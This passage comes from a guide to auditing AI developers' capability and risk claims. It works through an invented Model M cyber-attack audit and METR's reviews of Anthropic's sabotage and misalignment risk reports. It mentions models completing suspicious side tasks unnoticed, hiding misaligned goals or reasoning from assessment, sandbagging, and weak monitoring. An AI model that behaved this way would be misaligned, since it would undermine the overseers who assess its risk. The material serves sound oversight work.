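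The auditor should therefore trace each piece of evidence to its origin and look for a single mistake that could have produced all the evidence. The numbers in the formula will be rough, but writing them down forces the auditor to state which evidence the conclusion depends on. The auditor should also check whether the conclusion holds without the strongest piece.

The list should include evidence that stopped supporting the claim. When Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 mark on Anthropic's research suite, the company gave more weight to its survey. Anthropic also tracks the overall pace of improvement, because no acceleration at all would rule out acceleration caused by AI. When Mythos Preview was above the previous trend, Anthropic attributed the gain to other causes. Both decisions may have been right, but an auditor who read only the final argument would not see that two measures intended to rule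 out danger had failed to do so.

### Opinions about Model M

In the invented example, the developer sends the auditor a survey in which 12 of its security engineers all call Model M "unlikely" to solve most of the cyber-attack tasks. The auditor learns that nine of them had used only the public version, with its filters on, and that the engineers weren't asked about ten attempts per task. The survey is therefore almost useless as evidence about the agreed claim.

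The auditor learns more from two outside specialists. Working separately, and without knowing the threshold, they read the logs of the 51 tasks that Model M failed in the auditor's improved setup and mark the runs that nearly succeeded. To test their judgement, the auditor first gives them 20 failures from the developer's original runs, ten on tasks that Model M later solved and ten on tasks that it failed again. They mark seven of the first group and three of the second, so their judgement is useful but fallible.

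Both specialists mark the same 11 of the 51 failures as close. If further attempts solved four of those, the invented model would reach 47 out of 94, or 50%.

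## Deciding whether a claim is supported and reporting it

The auditor now has several scores for the same model and has to use them to reach a verdict. It helps to consider three questions separately: whether the developer's number is right, whether it measures the claimed capability, and whether it supports the developer's conclusion.

### The number, the measurement and the conclusion

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports include a problem of each kind. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model's own harmful actions contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4, partly because the model wasn't capable enough. Anthropic later made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6.

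Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. An auditor who learns of any error should likewise become more doubtful of the report's other experiments, even if the error made the model look more dangerous than it was.

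Another result was accurate but measured the wrong thing. Anthropic pointed out that people could easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions, and treated this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that being easy to trick is barely any evidence of how reliably a model handles complex tasks.

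A capability claim can also be too strong without affecting the conclusion. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples, might make the model reliable on hour-long software tasks. METR still agreed that the sabotage risk was low, because few people would pay for such a harness and reliability on hour-long tasks would probably fall far short of what sabotage requires.

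### Five verdicts

| Verdict | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The number survives the checks, the test measures the capability, and the result meets the rule in the audit plan |
| Supported only in a narrower form | The same is true under some of the claim's conditions, and that narrower claim still bears on the developer's decision |
| Not supported | The auditor could test the claim, but the evidence leaves open whether it is true |
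| Contradicted | Sound evidence shows that the claim is false |
| Not testable with the access given | The auditor lacked something essential, and the report names it |

The auditor can reach a verdict in this order:

1. Look for a contradiction. If a developer claims that its model can't do something, genuine successes can disprove the claim even if the auditor had only ordinary access.
2. If nothing contradicts the claim, ask whether the access was good enough to test it. If it wasn't, the claim is not testable.
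3. Apply the rule fixed in the audit plan. If the claim passes, it is supported.
4. If the claim fails, look for a narrower version that passes and ask whether it would still help the developer make the decision in question.
5. If no useful version passes, the claim is not supported.

The fourth step needs some discipline, because nearly every failed claim has a narrow version that is true. A model may stay below a cyber-attack threshold when it has no tools, but real attackers will give it tools, so the auditor should put that finding in the body of the report and not use it as the verdict.

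People often read "not supported" as "false", so the auditor should state what the verdict means, for example that the model may or may not be below the threshold. A claim that a model can do something is contradicted if a rerun under the developer's stated conditions gives a clearly lower score, but not if the model just fails a few times in a different setup.

Some claims are too vague for any verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where methods are least settled. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report does contain eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims, which gives a reviewer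 something definite to examine. But some of them say that an outcome is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and an auditor can't judge such a claim until the developer says roughly what probability those words mean.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

An auditor may believe a claim that the developer's evidence doesn't establish, as METR did in its May 2026 review of automated research. The report should therefore state the auditor's opinion of the claim separately from whether the evidence supports it.

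In its sabotage reviews, METR judged for each claim whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR also graded its objections as minor, significant, or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it.

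METR has now agreed three times that this kind of risk was low:

| Review | METR's agreement | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed with 14 of 16 claims and mostly agreed with two | The evidence in the report, the models' limited capabilities and experience with earlier models |
| March 2026, on Opus 4.6 | Agreed with 10 of 15 claims, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one | Partly, weeks of public use without a major incident |
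| October 2026, on Anthropic's models as of July | Best guess was that the risk was low | Mainly the models' limited capabilities |

Someone who read only the overall conclusions would miss how much weaker the support had become. In March, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's capability claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR also objected that the main evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to act independently was a small staff survey. Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks, and it hadn't used fine-tuning to test how well the model could conceal its reasoning.

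By October, METR's criticism was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models couldn't do enough damage, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training.

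This means that METR's agreement depended heavily on a capability claim that a more capable model could overturn. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's work got worse. The later models were more capable, so Anthropic needed stronger evidence to reach the same conclusion, and the October review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

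Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. A full audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditors gather enough evidence to make a wrong opinion unlikely, then state that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A review of quarterly accounts gives limited assurance. The auditors mostly question managers and look for odd patterns, and conclude only that they found no reason to believe the accounts were materially wrong.

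An auditor giving reasonable assurance on a capability claim might write, "In our opinion, the model solves fewer than half of these tasks under the stated conditions." An auditor giving limited assurance would write, "In three weeks of testing, we found nothing to suggest that the model solves half of these tasks or more." A hurried reader could easily think the two conclusions meant the same thing.

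The difference is especially large when the claim is that a model can't do something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is true, then runs tests that have a 40% chance of detecting the ability if the model has it and never produce a false positive. If the tests don't detect the ability, the probability that the claim is true rises only to about 63%. With a 95% chance of detection, it would rise to about 95%. An auditor who gives limited assurance should therefore estimate how likely the tests were to detect the ability if the model had it. At AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, an auditor can rarely give more than limited assurance that a model lacks an ability.

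In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5 that was close to limited assurance. METR had given the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on its capabilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR reported that it couldn't establish an upper limit with these tasks. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had supplied a little more evidence that pointed the same way. This judgement is reasonable, but most of the support for it came from outside the tests.

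The report should state the level of assurance beside each verdict, because one audit may give reasonable assurance about a score and only limited assurance about what the model could do with better tools.

### Comparing a score with a threshold

The burden of proof is on whoever makes a claim about a model's capability. A model can score below a threshold by chance, so to test a claim that its capability is below the threshold, the auditor should compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit, which is roughly the highest true rate compatible with the result. To test a claim that the model can do something, the auditor should use the lower limit instead.

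Even a score of zero has an upper limit. If $p$ is the chance of success on each independent attempt, the 95% upper limit after 50 straight failures is the value of $p$ that makes their probability, $(1-p)^{50}$, equal to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

A model that fails 50 times out of 50 may still have a true success rate of about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who used it 20 times would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need 299 straight failures. After $n$ straight failures, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately $3/n$.

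Developers face the same problem with thresholds that aren't test scores. For example, Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2 and added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is some evidence that the true factor was below 2. But the estimate is too close to 2 and too uncertain to either support or contradict that claim.

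METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar position. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning threshold is supposed to trigger action before anyone is sure of the danger, so a developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed it defeats its purpose.

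A strict rule will cause some harmless models to fail the audit, because few suites of difficult tasks are large enough to show that a model is below the threshold. If a model's true rate is 45% and the threshold is 50%, a test needs about 780 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of showing this. A developer in this position can pay for a larger suite or apply the safeguards required at the threshold. Either is better than mistakenly clearing a dangerous model.

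The confidence limit also accounts only for random variation. An auditor who adds a margin for possible sandbagging, or for a score that was still rising as the budget increased, should explain in the report how they chose its size.

### The verdict on Model M

In the invented example, the developer's count was nearly right. The auditor's corrections changed it from 31 out of 100 to 28 out of 94, which is a minor issue on METR's scale.

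The count was a poor measure of what an attacker could do with Model M, whose helpful-only version solved 43 of the 94 tasks in the auditor's better setup. For this score, the auditor calculates a Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula for small samples and for scores near zero:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

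Here $\hat{p} = 43/94 = 0.457$, $n = 94$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives

$$\frac{0.457 + 0.020 \pm 0.103}{1.041} = 0.459 \pm 0.099,$$

or about 36% to 56%. The audit plan requires the whole interval to lie below 50%, so the invented claim fails. Model M would have passed this part of the test with 37 successes or fewer. With 57 or more, the whole interval would have been above 50% and the auditor would have called the claim contradicted. Between those numbers, the verdict is "not supported".

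The claim would still be unsupported if it were only about these 94 tasks, as the invented developer might object, and the auditor shouldn't treat them as a sample from a larger set. The claim allows ten attempts per task. If Model M had just a 1% chance per attempt on each of the 51 tasks it failed, nine more attempts at each would add about four solved tasks on average, bringing the total to about 47, or half.

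The evidence does support the narrower claim that the released Model M solves fewer than half of the tasks with its safeguards on, the developer's harness and one attempt per task. The auditor's partial rerun scored higher than the original, but averaging the two runs where they overlap gives about 33%, with an upper limit of about 43%. The auditor reports this finding but not as the verdict, because the threshold is about skilled attackers, who would not limit themselves to those conditions.

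The developer's refusal to allow fine-tuning does not affect this verdict, because revealing any hidden ability could only have raised Model M's score.

### What the report has to tell the reader

**Scope, dates and access.** The report should identify the model, list the claims the auditor checked and those they left out, and describe exactly what they saw. METR (2026) did this concisely for Claude Mythos 5.1, so readers can see at once that it depended heavily on the developer. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access. METR also put the dates of its assessment at the top of its Frontier Risk Report so readers wouldn't assume that it covered later models.

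Auditors have to take some things on trust. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm or deny. One was that the company hadn't trained the model in a way that silently reduced a relevant capability. Another was that METR's access was good enough for it to match the best performance seen inside the company.

The follow-up questions were as useful as the checklist. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

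METR published its list of assumptions but did not have permission to publish Anthropic's answers. Where possible, an auditor should publish both the assumptions and the developer's answers, and explain which verdicts would change if an assumption were false.

**Redactions.** METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their extent, the stated reason for each, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden material affected any disagreement. In March 2026, METR applied the same tests to five redactions. Anthropic had said four of them protected intellectual property, but one of those four contained only commercially sensitive material. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, except that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

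This works when the redactions are small. In METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If the auditor can't publish the main evidence for a verdict, a second auditor with the same access should check the verdict.

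The developer should be able to correct factual errors but not change the findings. METR's terms with Anthropic have varied. In 2025, METR understood that Anthropic would review the text only to protect confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. For the October 2026 review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

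A developer's veto can affect a report even if it is never used, because reviewers who know about it may soften their wording before the developer sees the report. A better contract gives the developer a fixed period to send factual corrections with evidence and lets the auditor decide which to accept.

Corrections can also hide how weak the original argument was. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. That was a good result, but readers of the final documents can't see what Anthropic would have published without the review. For Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report and recommended the review of the original. It also marked the objections it had dropped because of information Anthropic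 shared privately.

**Dissent.** Auditors who have seen the same evidence may disagree, and wording they all accept can hide that. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, but the team said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. A report should say what the minority believed and which evidence they interpreted differently. Publishing an internal review alongside an external one, as Bowman and colleagues did, also shows readers any disagreement between the reviewers.

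The report should give a fixed expiry date for its verdict, as well as the conditions under which the verdict lapses. METR's reviews of the July 2026 models appeared in October and November, so readers who took them to describe Anthropic's newest models would have been months out of date.

Anthropic's sabotage reports also covered future models that met certain conditions. METR accepted most of this for Opus 4.6 but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, because weaker safeguards there might give the model more opportunity for sabotage. A verdict can therefore stop applying because of what a customer does, even if the model stays the same.

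In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so an audit at release can come too late. Release is still a sensible time to audit a claim about what customers can do with a product.

### Do developers act on the findings?

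The best available evidence is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

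Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

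The 86% figure measures public, attributed responses, so it probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A company may fix a problem quietly, or credit its own staff. Brundage and colleagues describe changes that developers made after government testing and before release, and these could easily leave no public trace. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 serious ones would remain without an adequate response. Readers also can't check that a fix worked if they can't see it.

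METR's experience suggests that developers respond more readily when the auditor can question them directly. Anthropic corrected its 2025 report after METR's questions. But Anthropic had already released the models to the public, so the review improved the argument for that decision after it was made.

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. An auditor can write some of this into the contract by requiring the developer to answer each adverse finding in writing by a set date, saying what it will change or why it won't. The auditor would then publish the answer and retest any fix. A private contract can't force the developer to make the change, but it can let the public see when the developer hasn't acted.

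### The report on Model M

The auditor's summary of the invented audit fits on one page:

| Part | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Original count | Supported with minor corrections: 28 of 94 instead of 31 of 100. Reasonable assurance |
| Claim that Model M is below 50% | Not supported. Model M may or may not be below the threshold |
| Access | 20 business days, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning traces, 100 original logs and two interviews. No fine-tuning or access to the weights |
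| Assumptions | The extra training that removed refusals did not change the model's hacking ability; the computing bills are complete |
| Redactions | Descriptions of two security flaws. No verdict depends on them |
| Dissent | One specialist would have called the claim contradicted, because 11 failures were close to success |
| Expiry | Six months, or any further training, new tool or higher token limit |

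The developer finds one factual mistake in the draft, a wrong figure for its original token limit, and the auditor corrects it. The developer also asks to change "not supported" to "broadly consistent with the developer's assessment". The auditor refuses and prints the request in an appendix.

Under the contract, the invented developer has 30 days to respond. It can pay for the nine remaining attempts at each unsolved task, although these can only raise the score, or it can treat Model M as having crossed the threshold and add the safeguards its policy requires. It chooses to add the safeguards.
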